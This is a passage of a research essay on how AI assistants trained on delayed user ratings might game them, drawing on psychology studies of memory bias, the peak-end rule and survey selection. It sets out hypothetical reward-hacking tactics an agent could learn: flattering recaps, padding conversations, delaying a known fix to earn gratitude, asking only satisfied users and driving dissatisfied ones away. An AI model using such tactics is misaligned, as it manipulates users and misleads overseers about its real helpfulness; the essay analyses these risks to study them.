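Later work suggests that the result depends heavily on the model, the situation and the training method. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of the four environments, leaving out booking-assistance. They trained 11 models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in settings where half the users were gameable. For each model, they measured how much more harmfully it treated gameable users than other users.

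In the therapy environment, larger models exploited gameable users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation. In the action-advice and politics environments, larger models exploited them more, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.72. The researchers then changed action-advice step by step to resemble therapy. The results came close to those for therapy only after they had told the model that it was a therapist, described the vulnerable users as vulnerable, and removed differences in writing style between the two groups. Larger models seem to be better both at heeding an explicit warning and at noticing and exploiting a subtle hint that someone wants approval.

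The training method probably also mattered. Eshuijs and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which here compared five responses to the same message. If a safety-trained model almost never encourages a gambler, probably none of the five responses will, and training has no harmful response to reinforce. KTO, as Williams and colleagues used it, picks the highest-rated conversations from a much larger batch, so a rare harmful response is more likely to enter the training data. Eshuijs and colleagues did not compare the two methods directly, but they did train two 7-billion-parameter models that had not had safety training. Both became highly exploitative in the therapy environment, unlike safety-trained models of the same size.

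This protection may be weaker against flattering recaps. Safety training teaches models not to encourage addiction, but a cheerful summary of someone's month looks harmless, so a safety-trained model might readily write one. The models also found innocent ways to please the simulated users, such as asking them a question, which tended to earn more reward in both advice environments. Nobody has tested whether a question about Omar's screen would also raise a real delayed rating.

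No published experiment appears to have trained an agent on delayed ratings while letting it influence what users recall. The simulated users in these studies were language models responding to text, with no actual month of experience to remember. A direct test would need real people, a real delay before they gave their ratings, and an agent that contacted a random subset of them before the rating. It would also need a measure of the outcome that did not depend on memory. Williams and colleagues note that repeatedly deploying and retraining their assistants with real users would have been very costly and might have raised ethical problems.

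### User feedback in a released product

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how pressure from user feedback can affect a product that millions of people use. OpenAI believes the update's changes, including the new signal from users' ratings, together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The same could happen with delayed ratings. Suppose a separate honesty check takes 0.5 off the reward for a misleading recap that adds 0.4 to the rating. The recap then lowers the reward by 0.1 overall, so training discourages it. If the company halves the weight of the check, the recap raises the reward by 0.15 overall, although neither the recap nor the users have changed.

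The update generally did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations before release, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because early users had reacted favourably, and later called this the wrong decision. User approval therefore influenced both the training and the decision to release.

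The ratings in this case were immediate, so the episode is not evidence about memory. But in response, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it was revising how it collects and uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". If it measures this by asking people later, many of them will have talked to ChatGPT again before they answer.

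## Do people remember their own choices too kindly?

Users often rate an assistant for helping with something they chose themselves, such as a laptop or a course. People tend to remember the option they chose as better than it was, and the one they rejected as worse. This tendency, called choice-supportive bias, could raise a delayed rating even if the agent did nothing to encourage it, and an agent might also find ways to strengthen the bias. Psychologists have mostly studied it with invented choices, and none of the experiments described here asked anyone to rate an adviser, so applying them to delayed ratings is an inference.

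### Matching features to options

In *Misremembrance of Options Past* (2000), Mather, Shafir and Johnson asked students to choose between two people, each described by a list of good and bad features. In one scenario, the two were possible roommates. One was good at resolving conflicts but often passed out drunk at parties. The other had a car to lend but left dirty laundry around the room. After some unrelated tasks, the students saw the old features mixed with a few new ones and had to decide whether each had belonged to the first person, the second person or neither.

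To score the answers, the researchers first measured how far each student's memory favoured one option, A, over the other, B:

(share of good features given to A + share of bad features given to B) − (share of bad features given to A + share of good features given to B)

Suppose a student attributes 60% of the good features and 40% of the bad ones to A, attributes 40% of the good ones and 50% of the bad ones to B, and calls the rest new. The student's score is (0.6 + 0.5) − (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.3. That could mean that A was the better roommate, so the researchers compared each student with everyone else in the same scenario by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. With an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.4, this student would get 0.5. The researchers then reversed the sign for students who had chosen B. If people's choices had nothing to do with their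 memories, these scores would average zero.

| Scenario | Students | Delay | All features | Good features | Bad features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job candidates | 142 | 5 minutes | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Blind dates | 75 | 45 minutes | 0.22 | 0.38 | −0.19 |
| Roommates | 77 | 45 minutes | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Roommates, new group | 172 | 5 minutes | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Roommates, crossing out the one they rejected | 207 | 5 minutes | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.13 |

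The average bias across all features was significantly above zero in every group. In three of the five groups, the bias was also significant for the new features alone. The students first read those features in the test, so they could not have paid special attention to them while choosing. Some of the bias must therefore arise when people try to remember. Mather and colleagues suggest that when people are unsure which option a feature belonged to, they assume that a good feature probably belonged to the one they chose.

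The bias came mostly from the good features. The students matched 95% of the bad features they recognised to the right job candidate, but only 82% of the good ones. If Ruth's memory works the same way, she might credit her light laptop with the other model's better keyboard but still remember which of the two had the weak battery.

*Choice-Supportive Misremembering*, a review by Lind, Visentini and colleagues (2017), found solid evidence that people match features to the wrong option when they work through a list like this one, but much weaker evidence for other kinds of error and other kinds of test. In two experiments with 139 and 122 participants, people recalled the features without a list, and their memories did not favour what they had chosen. A rating request doesn't come with a list of features either. The longest delay in the experiments the review covered was two days, far shorter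 than Ruth's month.

### What people believe they chose

People sometimes misremember which option they chose. Henkel and Mather (2007), in *Memory attributions for choices*, used these errors to separate what people chose from what they believed they had chosen. Eighty students chose between two options in each of five scenarios, including cars, apartments and internships. Two days later, 50 of them misremembered at least one choice. In those cases, their memories favoured the option they thought they had chosen, with an average score of 0.56 on the same kind of scale. The average for correctly remembered choices was 0.28, which was not significantly different.

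This did not settle whether students' beliefs about what they had chosen shaped their memories or the other way round. A student who vividly recalls a car's faults may conclude that she rejected it. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore supplied the belief themselves. Sixty-one other students made the same kinds of choices and came back a week later for a memory test. On each page, one option was already circled, and the researchers told the students they had picked it. In two of the four scenarios analysed, they had actually rejected it.

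Only four students said they thought they had chosen differently. The researchers left out these four, along with nine who had not given reasons for at least one of the false choices. The remaining 48 favoured the circled option in their memories about equally whether the reminder was true (0.47) or false (0.50). They gave reasons for choices they had never made, and on average they reported remembering those choices about as clearly as their real ones. They also reported more vivid memories of features that supported the supposed choice.

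This matters because an assistant can easily restate a user's choice in conversation. Henkel and Mather note that tactics which change consumers' beliefs about what they chose could alter what they recollect. Ruth is unlikely to forget which laptop she bought, since she uses it most days, but she may be less sure why she bought it or how close she came to buying the other one. The assistant could tell her, "You went for the light one because the screen mattered most to you," although she had insisted on the battery. The students' results don't show whether she would accept this, because their false reminders were about what they had chosen, not why. The second experiment also had no group without reminders, so it cannot show whether a true reminder strengthens people's existing bias.

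Research on *choice blindness* suggests that people can accept a false account of a choice within moments of making it. In an experiment by Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), participants picked the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter then handed them a picture and asked them to explain their choice, but sometimes secretly swapped in the face they had rejected. Henkel and Mather recount that participants rarely noticed the swap and gave reasons for preferring that face.

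In follow-up experiments, people chose again from the same pairs and were more likely to switch their preference on pairs where the experimenter had made a swap. This happened even when two people had decided together and either could have remembered the original choice. One proposed explanation is that people form a belief about what they chose when they see the apparent result, which would fit Henkel and Mather's findings on memory. However, people have little reason to remember a choice between two strangers' faces, and a buyer would notice if somebody swapped her laptop.

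An assistant may also give a biased account of a decision before anyone has trained it on delayed ratings. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation*, tested language models on a version of the feature-matching task. When assigning good features, GPT-4o-mini favoured the option it had chosen, with a gap of 0.32 between the chosen and rejected options, and GPT-4o showed a gap of 0.12. After further training on examples designed to break the link between choice and evaluation, the gaps were −0.07 and 0.01. The models had made these choices themselves, so they might describe a user's choice differently. But if an assistant already writes recaps that favour whatever it recommended, training on delayed ratings could reinforce those recaps from the start.

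### Do attitudes follow choices?

People might also come to like an option more because they chose it, even if they remember its features correctly. The best-known explanation is dissonance reduction, from the theory of cognitive dissonance that the psychologist Leon Festinger published in 1957. According to the theory, people feel discomfort when an attitude conflicts with their behaviour, and they can ease it by changing the attitude. Ruth, who bought the light laptop although the other one had a bigger battery, could ease her discomfort by deciding that a long battery life is not so important.

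Jack Brehm tested this idea in 1956 with a method now called the free-choice design. Participants rated several items, chose between two that they had rated about equally, and then rated them again. Ratings tended to rise for the chosen item and fall for the rejected one. Psychologists call this widening gap *spreading*, and for decades they took it as evidence that choosing changes what people like.

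Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), argued that ratings could spread in this way without any change of attitude. Suppose 100 people each rate a red mug and a blue mug at 5 out of 10. These first ratings are too rough to show that half of them really like the red mug at 5.5 and the blue one at 4.5, while the other half feel the reverse. When they choose, 80 pick the mug they prefer and 20 pick the other by mistake. They then rate both mugs again, and this time the ratings match their real feelings. The averages are:

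chosen mug = 0.8 × 5.5 + 0.2 × 4.5 = 5.3

rejected mug = 0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 5.5 = 4.7

The ratings have spread by 0.6 points, although everyone likes both mugs exactly as much as before. The choice only revealed which mug each person already preferred.

Researchers can check for this by having a second group rate the mugs twice before choosing. If they then sort this group's ratings by what people later chose, the same 0.6-point spread appears, and the choice cannot have caused it. Only spread beyond that amount in the original group would be an effect of choosing.

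Another way is to use a "blind choice", in which people pick between options they cannot see, so the pick cannot reveal what they already liked. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (2015), point out that ratings have spread in blind-choice experiments too. They also show that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof is incorrect as a general result, though a more limited version holds. The original design can therefore mislead, as with the mugs, but does not necessarily do so.

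In the follow-up work on choice blindness, the experimenter made it seem that participants had chosen the face they had liked less. A later shift towards that face is also hard to explain as a preference they already had. Together, these experiments suggest that choosing something, or believing that one chose it, can make people like it somewhat more. They provide little basis for estimating how much more Ruth would like her laptop after a month of use.

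### Does it matter whether people feel free?

A second line of dissonance research concerned people who had acted against their own views. In Festinger and Carlsmith's 1959 experiment, participants received either a small or a large reward for doing so. Dissonance theory predicts that a large reward is enough to justify the behaviour, so people don't need to change their minds. A small reward isn't enough, so their attitudes should move towards their behaviour.

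Later researchers usually varied how free participants felt to refuse, rather than how much they were paid. In this method, called *induced compliance*, they might ask students to write an essay in favour of higher tuition fees, and either remind them that taking part was voluntary or simply tell them to write. Studies typically found that the students who had been free to refuse ended up with attitudes closer to the essay. If feeling free makes people defend what they did, an assistant that tells users "It's entirely your decision" could raise its later rating without improving the outcome.

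The evidence for this has become much weaker. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) was based on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper. That experiment had only 30 participants and found a Cohen's *d* of 2.40, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A typical value in social psychology is between 0.3 and 0.45, and two meta-analyses of induced-compliance experiments had put the average effect at 0.81 and 0.51.

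The replication had 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Some wrote an essay against their own view after hearing that they were free to refuse, some wrote one without this emphasis, and others wrote a neutral essay. The emphasis on freedom made no significant difference to attitudes. But the attitudes of people who had argued against their own view differed significantly from those of people who had written a neutral essay. Dissonance might explain this difference, but people may also have persuaded themselves by thinking of arguments.

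On this evidence, an assistant would gain little from reminding Ruth that she was free to choose. It might gain more by asking her to list the reasons her laptop was a good buy, but the replication measured attitudes right after the essay, not weeks later.

### Choosing for oneself and taking advice

Memory experiments give more support to the idea that people remember options differently when they choose for themselves. Lind and colleagues review one in which 47 students chose between pairs of houses, roommates and cars, while another 47 imagined that someone had assigned them one of each pair. After about 45 minutes, the students who had chosen remembered their options favourably, with an average score of 0.10. The others averaged −0.07, which was not significantly different from zero.

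Suppose two versions of an assistant lead Ruth to the same laptop. One tells her to buy it. The other describes three models, asks what matters to her and lets her reach the same conclusion. If she feels the decision was her own only with the second version, she may remember that laptop more kindly and give a higher delayed rating, even if her month with it was the same in both cases.

People can also remember an option kindly when someone else picked it for them. Benney and Henkel (2006) let some participants choose freely and assigned options to the rest. They led some of the second group to believe that their option had been picked at random, and others that it had been picked in their best interest, based on their personality profile. Participants' memories favoured the option they received if they had chosen it themselves or believed it had been picked for their benefit, but not if they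 believed it had been picked at random.

Benney and Henkel's experiment is the closest evidence to an assistant's recommendation, and it complicates the comparison between the two assistants. A favorable memory may depend on believing that somebody picked the option for good reasons. If so, an assistant that told Ruth how carefully it had matched the laptop to her needs might leave her with as favorable a memory as one that let her feel the decision was hers. Her rating would also depend on whether she credits the assistant or herself, which the experiment did not measure.

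These scores can't be converted into *m*, the number of rating points that a change in recollection adds. A score of 0.4 describes how people sorted features compared with others in the same experiment, and someone who misremembers a keyboard may not care about keyboards. A direct test would randomly vary how an assistant described its role, keep the purchases the same, and compare the ratings a month later.

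### Regret, disappointment and failure

Other reactions lower a rating, and so can a product that fails. People feel *regret* when they think another choice would have turned out better, and *disappointment* when an outcome falls short of what they expected. Ruth might feel disappointed if her laptop's battery doesn't last the full day the assistant promised, and regret her choice when a colleague with the cheaper laptop works through a whole train journey without a charger.

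Mather and colleagues found that people remembered the option they had chosen more favourably than the one they had given up, and suggest that this choice-supportive memory may help people avoid regret. They had also considered whether regret might reverse the bias by making people dwell on the good features of the option they gave up. Their experiment provides little evidence about how people remember a choice after it has gone wrong, because the students never had to live with their choices.

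Evidence from users suggests that a clear failure usually outweighs any tendency to remember one's own choices kindly. Buyers in the shopping study by Liang and colleagues had made the purchase themselves, yet their ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback still fell sharply after the outcome. Sharma and colleagues also found low approval in conversations where users had acted against their own values. Both studies show that people can still mark down an assistant that helped with a decision they made themselves, though neither allowed a month for memories to soften.

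How kindly a user can reinterpret an outcome depends partly on what they wanted. Many real purchases are less clear-cut than those in the shopping study. Lind and colleagues describe experiments in which people chose between patients who needed surgery and later recalled the facts about them. Their memories shifted in favour of their decisions, and the shift was larger for facts that conflicted with the decision than for the attribute that had decided it. In another experiment in the review, people's memories after a long delay were more biased when the two options had been similarly attractive.

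If the same holds for Ruth, she is unlikely to remember the battery more kindly, because it was the one thing she insisted on and it failed her on six days. She could more easily change her mind about the keyboard, the weight or whether the screen was worth the extra money. Omar's laptop brought him a moderate benefit and no great trouble, so his view could shift more easily still, particularly if he found it hard to choose.

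The rejected option is easier to misremember because nothing corrects the memory. Ruth notices her laptop's weakness whenever it shuts down in the afternoon. She never uses the cheaper one, so she could come to believe that its screen was unbearable and never find out otherwise. She could remember her own month accurately but judge it by an ever lower standard.

Advice about careers or relationships may leave the most room for remembering a choice too kindly, because the outcomes are mixed and slow to appear, and nobody sees how the other choice would have gone. Mather and colleagues expect somewhat less distortion for important decisions, since these may leave richer memories that people are less likely to confuse. But people can misremember important experiences too. Henkel and Mather cite research showing that people remembered their school grades as higher than they had been, and that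 women remembered pregnancy and childbirth more positively than they had described them in their journals at the time.

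## Which moments of an experience decide the later rating?

Even if Ruth never thinks about the cheaper laptop again, she has to turn a whole month into one number. According to the *peak-end rule*, how good or bad people remember an experience being depends more on its most intense moment and its last moment than on how long it lasted. Psychologists call the small weight people give to length *duration neglect*. If both apply to ratings of AI assistants, an agent could raise a delayed rating by improving a few moments and ignoring the rest.

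### Cold water and a longer colonoscopy

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) asked 32 male students to hold one hand in painfully cold water, at 14 °C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the researchers warmed the water by about one degree, which made it less unpleasant but still unpleasant. The researchers then told the students to choose which trial to repeat.

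Of the 32 students, 22 chose the longer trial, even though it contained all the pain of the short one plus another half-minute. During the trials, they had reported their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds, average discomfort in the two trials was almost the same, at 8.4 and 8.3, and in the last half-minute of the longer trial it fell by 2.65 points. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the longer trial. The other 11 students, who had felt little or no relief, split almost evenly between the two trials.

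Most of the students knew that the longer trial had lasted longer, so forgetting its length does not explain their choice of it. Six thought it had been the shorter one, and nine noticed no difference. On average, the students still said that the longer trial had caused less discomfort overall, leaving its length out of their judgment.

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) argue that adding unpleasant moments should make an experience worse overall, a principle called temporal monotonicity. The students' choices violated this principle. When the researchers repeated the experiment without asking participants to report their discomfort during the trials, 24 of 37 still chose the longer trial.

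Colonoscopy patients showed similar results. Kahneman and colleagues describe a study in which Redelmeier and Kahneman asked patients to rate their discomfort every minute, then to judge the whole procedure immediately afterwards and again a month later. Discomfort at the worst and final moments together predicted both judgments well. The procedures lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, but their length had no significant effect on either judgment. The second judgment is useful here because it came after about as long a wait as Ruth's.

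That study only observed patients, so it could not show the effect of changing the ending. *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) tested this with 682 patients. For a randomly chosen half, doctors left the tip of the instrument in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This made the procedure slightly longer but its final minutes less painful.

| Measure | Usual procedure | Extended procedure |
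|---|---|---|
| Worst pain (0 to 10) | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Average pain (0 to 10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Pain in the last three minutes (0 to 10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Total discomfort, as remembered (0 to 10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Ranked it worst on a list of unpleasant experiences | 14.0% | 8.3% |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The differences in remembered discomfort and in ranking were statistically significant. The difference in return rates became significant only after the researchers adjusted for patients' medical history, their reasons for the procedure and what doctors had found.

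The half-point difference in remembered discomfort is about a fifth of a standard deviation. If a better ending raised ratings of an assistant by the same fraction, the difference would be twice its standard error with 200 users in each group. The comparison is rough because the patients were rating pain rather than advice, and they did so as soon as any sedation had worn off.

### Two support sessions

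Ruth went back to the assistant twice for help with her laptop's settings. Suppose someone had scored her frustration each minute from 0 (none) to 10 (worst).

In the first session, the assistant solves a user's problem in the fourth minute, and the conversation ends while she is still annoyed. In the second, it solves a similar problem just as quickly, but then takes her through two more minutes of unnecessary checks, which irritate her less than the earlier minutes did.

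| Session | Frustration, minute by minute | Total | Average | Average of worst and last minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 4, 7, 8 | 21 | 5.25 | 8 |
| Second | 2, 4, 7, 8, 5, 3 | 29 | 4.83 | 5.5 |

The second session contains everything in the first and eight more points of frustration. If Ruth's memory depends on the worst and last minutes, she will still remember it as the better session. In an earlier study that Kahneman and colleagues describe, people made the same mistake about a stranger's discomfort. They judged ratings that ran 2, 5, 8 to be much worse than ratings that ran 2, 5, 8, 4.

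The plain average also favours the second session, because the extra minutes are less frustrating than the earlier ones. Ruth would need to add up the frustration of every minute to see that the second session involved more of it. An agent could therefore gain from padding a conversation even if the peak-end rule were wrong, as long as people ignored duration and the padding was more pleasant than what came before.

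### How well does the rule predict?

Many studies support the peak-end rule, though a plain average often predicts people's judgments about as well. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis of 174 results, found a correlation of 0.58 between the peak and end of an experience and people's later evaluation of it, so the two moments accounted for about a third of the variation in evaluations. The overall average predicted evaluations about as well. The first moment and the least intense moment predicted less, and duration had essentially no effect. The evidence for duration neglect is clearer than the evidence that people rely on the peak and end instead of the average.

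The effects of the three measures are hard to separate because the measures usually rise and fall together. A working day with a dreadful worst hour tends to have a poor average too. In the colonoscopy trial, Redelmeier and colleagues found that average pain correlated 0.56 with remembered discomfort, compared with 0.44 for the worst moment and 0.33 for the final minutes. These correlations don't show how much a user's rating would rise if an agent improved only the ending. The trial's randomized comparison is better evidence, because it changed the ending and left the rest of the procedure much the same. Tully and Meyvis, in *Questioning the end effect* (2016), dispute that endings carry extra weight simply because they come last.

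*Which Moments Matter?* (Bosch, Ihme and Bohmann, 2026) tested how well different summaries of passengers' ratings during a public transport trip predicted their rating at the end. The study used experience sampling, a method of asking people about their experience during daily life. It asked 349 passengers in three German cities to rate their trips on a phone every five minutes, and again at the end. The summaries were compared on the same 2,576 trips, which lasted 32 minutes on average. The table gives the Akaike information criterion (AIC), for which lower values mean a better fit.

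| Summary of the trip | AIC |
|---|---|
| Worst moment and last moment | 3,330 |
| Last moment only | 3,509 |
| Average of all moments | 3,768 |
| Worst moment only | 3,858 |
| Most extreme moment, good or bad, and last moment | 3,920 |
| Length of the trip | 5,844 |

The best summary, which Bosch and her co-authors call the minimum-end rule, explained 65% of the variation in the final ratings. For a painful procedure, it is the same as the peak-end rule, because the most intense moment is also the worst. The rules differ for mixed experiences such as a train journey or a month with a laptop, where the most intense moment can be pleasant. On the train trips, a very good moment did not make up for a very bad one.

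In the researchers' model, a one-point increase in the average of the worst and last ratings was associated with an increase of 0.87 in the final rating. If only the last rating rose by a point, the predicted increase would be about 0.43. Because this is an association, an agent that deliberately improved the last moment might gain less.

The study may also overstate the importance of the ending. Passengers answered almost the same questions within minutes, and might have repeated their last answer. Bosch and colleagues checked this by using the second-to-last rating in place of the last one, and the combination with the worst moment still predicted best. They suggest that future studies ask again a few hours later. They also discuss an earlier transport study by Abenoza and colleagues in which an average weighted by duration did better than rules such as peak-end. Passengers in that study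 rated each leg of the journey only afterwards, which may partly explain the different results.

If a minimum-end rule held for assistants, an agent would have good reason to prevent a user's worst day, since nothing it did later could change how bad that day had been. But it would have much less reason to prevent other bad days. Ruth's battery died on six afternoons. If all six were equally bad, preventing five of them would leave her worst and last moments the same, and her rating might hardly change.

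### When the experience has no clear end

A colonoscopy or a train journey ends at a definite moment, but Ruth will still be using her laptop after she rates the advice. In such cases, the most recent experience may affect the rating the way an ending would.

Finley, Boz and colleagues (2018), in *Does Network Quality Matter?*, compared 2,224 Finnish phone users' satisfaction with their mobile connection speed against speed tests the users had run over the previous year. The slowest, median and most recent download speeds all predicted satisfaction. For 95% of users, the most recent test took place less than ten minutes before they finished the questionnaire. Because the median also predicted satisfaction, people seem to have drawn on their general experience as well as a few moments.

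All these users had seen their test results, and the models fit the data only moderately well. Still, the study suggests that when an experience is still going on, whatever happened just before the question can influence the answer. For Ruth, that could be a good day with the laptop or a friendly message from the assistant. A company can choose which moment comes last by timing the survey.

A long delay may weaken the effect of particular moments on the rating. Finley and colleagues note that people who evaluate something months or years later rely less on snapshots of the experience and more on general knowledge. The colonoscopy patients' judgments still followed the worst and final moments after one month, but they were recalling a single, unusual event that lasted about an hour at most. With a month of ordinary laptop use, a general belief that the machine is good or bad might replace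 memories of particular moments sooner. An agent trying to raise a rating given after a year might then gain more by influencing that belief than by making the last week pleasant.

### Poor starts in AI conversations

A bad start to an AI conversation does not necessarily lead to a low rating. *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (Gooding and Grefenstette, 2025) analyses about 2,100 conversations between an assistant and paid participants, who rated their satisfaction on a five-point scale. The researchers turned each message into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how far apart the messages were.

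Satisfaction was highest when the assistant's first reply was far in meaning from the user's request but the rest of the conversation flowed smoothly. It was lowest when the first reply was close to the request but the conversation then shifted abruptly between messages. Gooding and Grefenstette interpret the first pattern as recovery from an early error and call the second a "Broken Promise".

The data don't show that users were rewarding a recovery. A first reply can be far from the request without being wrong, as when the assistant asks a useful question. Users with easier or more interesting tasks may also have had smoother conversations. The researchers chose these patterns for closer analysis because they were among the largest of the many they had screened, and effects selected this way tend to look bigger than they are. The participants were rating conversations of about nine turns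 and had no later outcome to consider.

In the same data, each additional turn was associated with a rating about 0.08 points lower, which is evidence against padding conversations. Length had no such effect on the colonoscopy patients' ratings. Users may dislike spending time on a longer conversation, or conversations may run longer when the assistant is failing. If users dislike the extra time, Ruth might mark the second support session down for its length, even though it ended better.

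Gooding and Grefenstette also propose using these patterns to train assistants. A model that used only the shape and timing of conversations correctly predicted which of two had the higher rating in 68% of cases. A language model that read the full text was correct in 70%, and combining the two raised this to 80%. The researchers tested these predictions on existing conversations and did not train an assistant with them. If a company did, an agent might learn to produce the pattern of a successful recovery without being any more helpful.

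Marketing researchers have long studied a related idea, the *service recovery paradox*, which holds that customers whose problem was fixed well can end up more satisfied than customers who never had a problem. Some studies find this effect, but in others even a good repair leaves customers less satisfied than if nothing had gone wrong.

For training, the important comparison is with customers who had no problem. If repair merely limits the damage, an agent has good reason to fix problems but not to let them happen. It could gain from a preventable problem only if the repair left users happier than they would have been without one. Gooding and Grefenstette do not establish that this happens. They found the highest satisfaction after a poor start, but they conclude only that a recovery can be more satisfying than a consistently mediocre performance, and they did not randomly assign users to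 good and bad starts.

### What could an agent gain from a good ending?

The simplest technique is to put good news last. Suppose the assistant has to tell Omar that the shop has refused to refund his delivery charge, but that it has found him a free warranty extension. He gets the same outcome whichever he hears first. If hearing about the warranty last raises his rating, the order counts as gaming, unless a more pleasant memory is itself a benefit to him. This order does him no obvious harm, and a considerate human adviser might choose it too. Holding back bad news that he needed to act on, such as a deadline for returning the laptop, would harm him.

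Ending on a success can also be good service. In Ruth's second support session, the two extra minutes were padding because she did not need the checks. If the new setting sometimes failed, the same checks would still improve the ending, but they could also spare her another dead battery. The rating alone would not show whether the checks were useful. An agent might also save an easy task for the end of a session, or delay a helpful tip until shortly before the survey, leaving the user without its benefit in the meantime.

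Repairing a preventable fault would cost the user more. Suppose one battery setting would have prevented all six of Ruth's bad days, and the assistant knew this when she bought the laptop. It could tell her on the first day or wait until her battery had died six times. With the earlier invented values of +2 for a good day and −3 for a bad one, her twenty working days would compare as follows:

| When the assistant explains the setting | Total for the month | Worst day | Last day | Average of worst and last |
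|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day | +40 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| After six bad days | +10 | −3 | +2 | −0.5 |

Ruth loses 30 points when the agent waits, and under a minimum-end rule she also remembers the month less kindly, because the worst day stays in her memory after the repair. The agent would gain by waiting only if her gratitude added more than 2.5 points on this scale. If she judged the month only by its last day, the two cases would tie, and even slight gratitude would favour waiting. She may well feel some, because she can see the assistant fix a problem but might never know that it had prevented one.

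How training assigns credit could make matters worse. If training credits Ruth's rating to the whole month's messages, an agent that explained the setting on the first day would usually earn more than one that waited. If it credits the rating only to the last few messages, it would reinforce the repair but would not train the agent to mention the setting sooner.

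## How much depends on when and how users are asked?

In the examples so far, Ruth's rating request arrives on the thirtieth day, whatever has happened that week. If the assistant controlled rating requests, it could decide whom to ask, when, and in what words. Choosing whom to ask can raise the average rating even if nobody's opinion changes. Timing and wording can also change the answer a particular user gives.

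### Asking only after a success

Suppose an assistant has 100 users whose opinions never change. Sixty of them would rate it 4 on any day, and the other forty would rate it 2. If everyone answers, the average is 3.2. Now suppose the assistant sends a request only when it has just solved a problem for someone, which happens more often with users who already like it:

| Users | Number | Rating on any day | Had a problem solved this week |
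|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 60 | 4 | 45 |
| Dissatisfied | 40 | 2 | 10 |

The average among the 55 users who receive a request is (45 × 4 + 10 × 2)/55, or about 3.6. The assistant has gained 0.4 points without helping anyone more than before. In this example, the timing of requests raises the average only by changing which users are asked.

Having a problem solved might also lead real users to give higher ratings. If each of the 55 users gave 0.2 points more just after a success, the average would be about 3.8. A company could separate the two effects by randomly splitting users who had just had a success, asking half immediately and the other half at a random later time. The difference between the two halves' average ratings would show the effect of asking right after a success. The rest of the gain over 3.2 would come from asking a more satisfied group.

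Whether training teaches an agent to choose which users to ask for ratings depends partly on how the company scores missing ratings. Suppose the agent's reward is the sum of all ratings, and a user who is never asked counts as zero. On a scale from 1 to 5, even a 2 adds to the sum, so the agent does best by asking everyone. If the company shifts the scale to run from −2 to +2, that 2 becomes −1, and the agent does better by not asking dissatisfied users. Rewarding the average of the ratings received has a similar effect, because the agent can raise the average by not asking users who are likely to rate below it.

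### Users who have already left

The same bias can arise even when the agent has no control over the request. People who had a bad experience may stop using an assistant, and a company that surveys only its active users will miss many of them.

Xiu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), most of them at Apple, studied how much an unhelpful reply discourages people from coming back in *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants*. They sampled one exchange from each of about 14,000 users of a smartphone assistant, and reviewers judged whether the reply had been helpful. Comparing otherwise similar users, they estimated that an unhelpful reply made people less likely to return. The difference peaked at 3.2 percentage points after about 24 hours and was no longer significant after about a week. Because the study was observational, the estimate could be wrong if the researchers missed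 something that affects both the quality of a reply and the chance of returning.

They then calculated how such a gap would distort a survey. Let s be the true share of satisfied users, and let Δp be how much less likely dissatisfied users are to return. If the total number of active users stays about the same from one period to the next, their formula simplifies to:

satisfaction among active users = s / (1 − (1 − s)Δp)

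In their example, s is 60% and Δp is 0.3. In the simplest case, 600 of 1,000 users are satisfied, and all 600 return. Of the 400 dissatisfied users, 120 (30%) leave and 280 return. A survey of the remaining 880 would find that 600, or 68%, were satisfied.

A Δp of 0.3 is almost ten times the largest gap that Xiu and colleagues measured, which was 0.032. With that gap, the survey would show 60.8% instead of 60%, so a single bad reply hardly changes the result. A month of bad replies might drive away many more people, but the study did not estimate that.

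Its second part does suggest that some users are more likely to leave than others. Among people who seemed new to the assistant, those who soon gave up had made more complex or unusual requests than those who stayed. The assistant was nearly three times as likely to fail on such requests, and over time the new users' requests came to resemble those of existing users. A survey of remaining users can therefore miss some of the people the assistant failed and some of the tasks it handles badly.

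An outcome-rewarded agent could therefore gain by driving dissatisfied users away. Suppose an assistant's curt replies to complaints cause half of the 400 dissatisfied users to leave before the thirtieth day. Satisfaction among the remaining users would be 600 out of 800, or 75%. Xiu and colleagues suggest sampling from a fuller list of users instead of only those active in a given period. Ruth would then receive a rating request even if she had stopped using the assistant after the second week.

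### Does the delay itself change the rating?

*Asking for Customer Reviews at the Right Time* (Jung, Ryu and colleagues, 2023) describes two field experiments in which customers of online shops were randomly assigned to receive a review reminder or not. According to *When Is the Best Time to Ask Customers for a Review?*, an article on the same research, reminders sent the next day made customers less likely to post a review, while reminders sent 13 days later made them more likely to. The researchers attribute this to early reminders feeling pushy and later ones helping people who would otherwise have forgotten.

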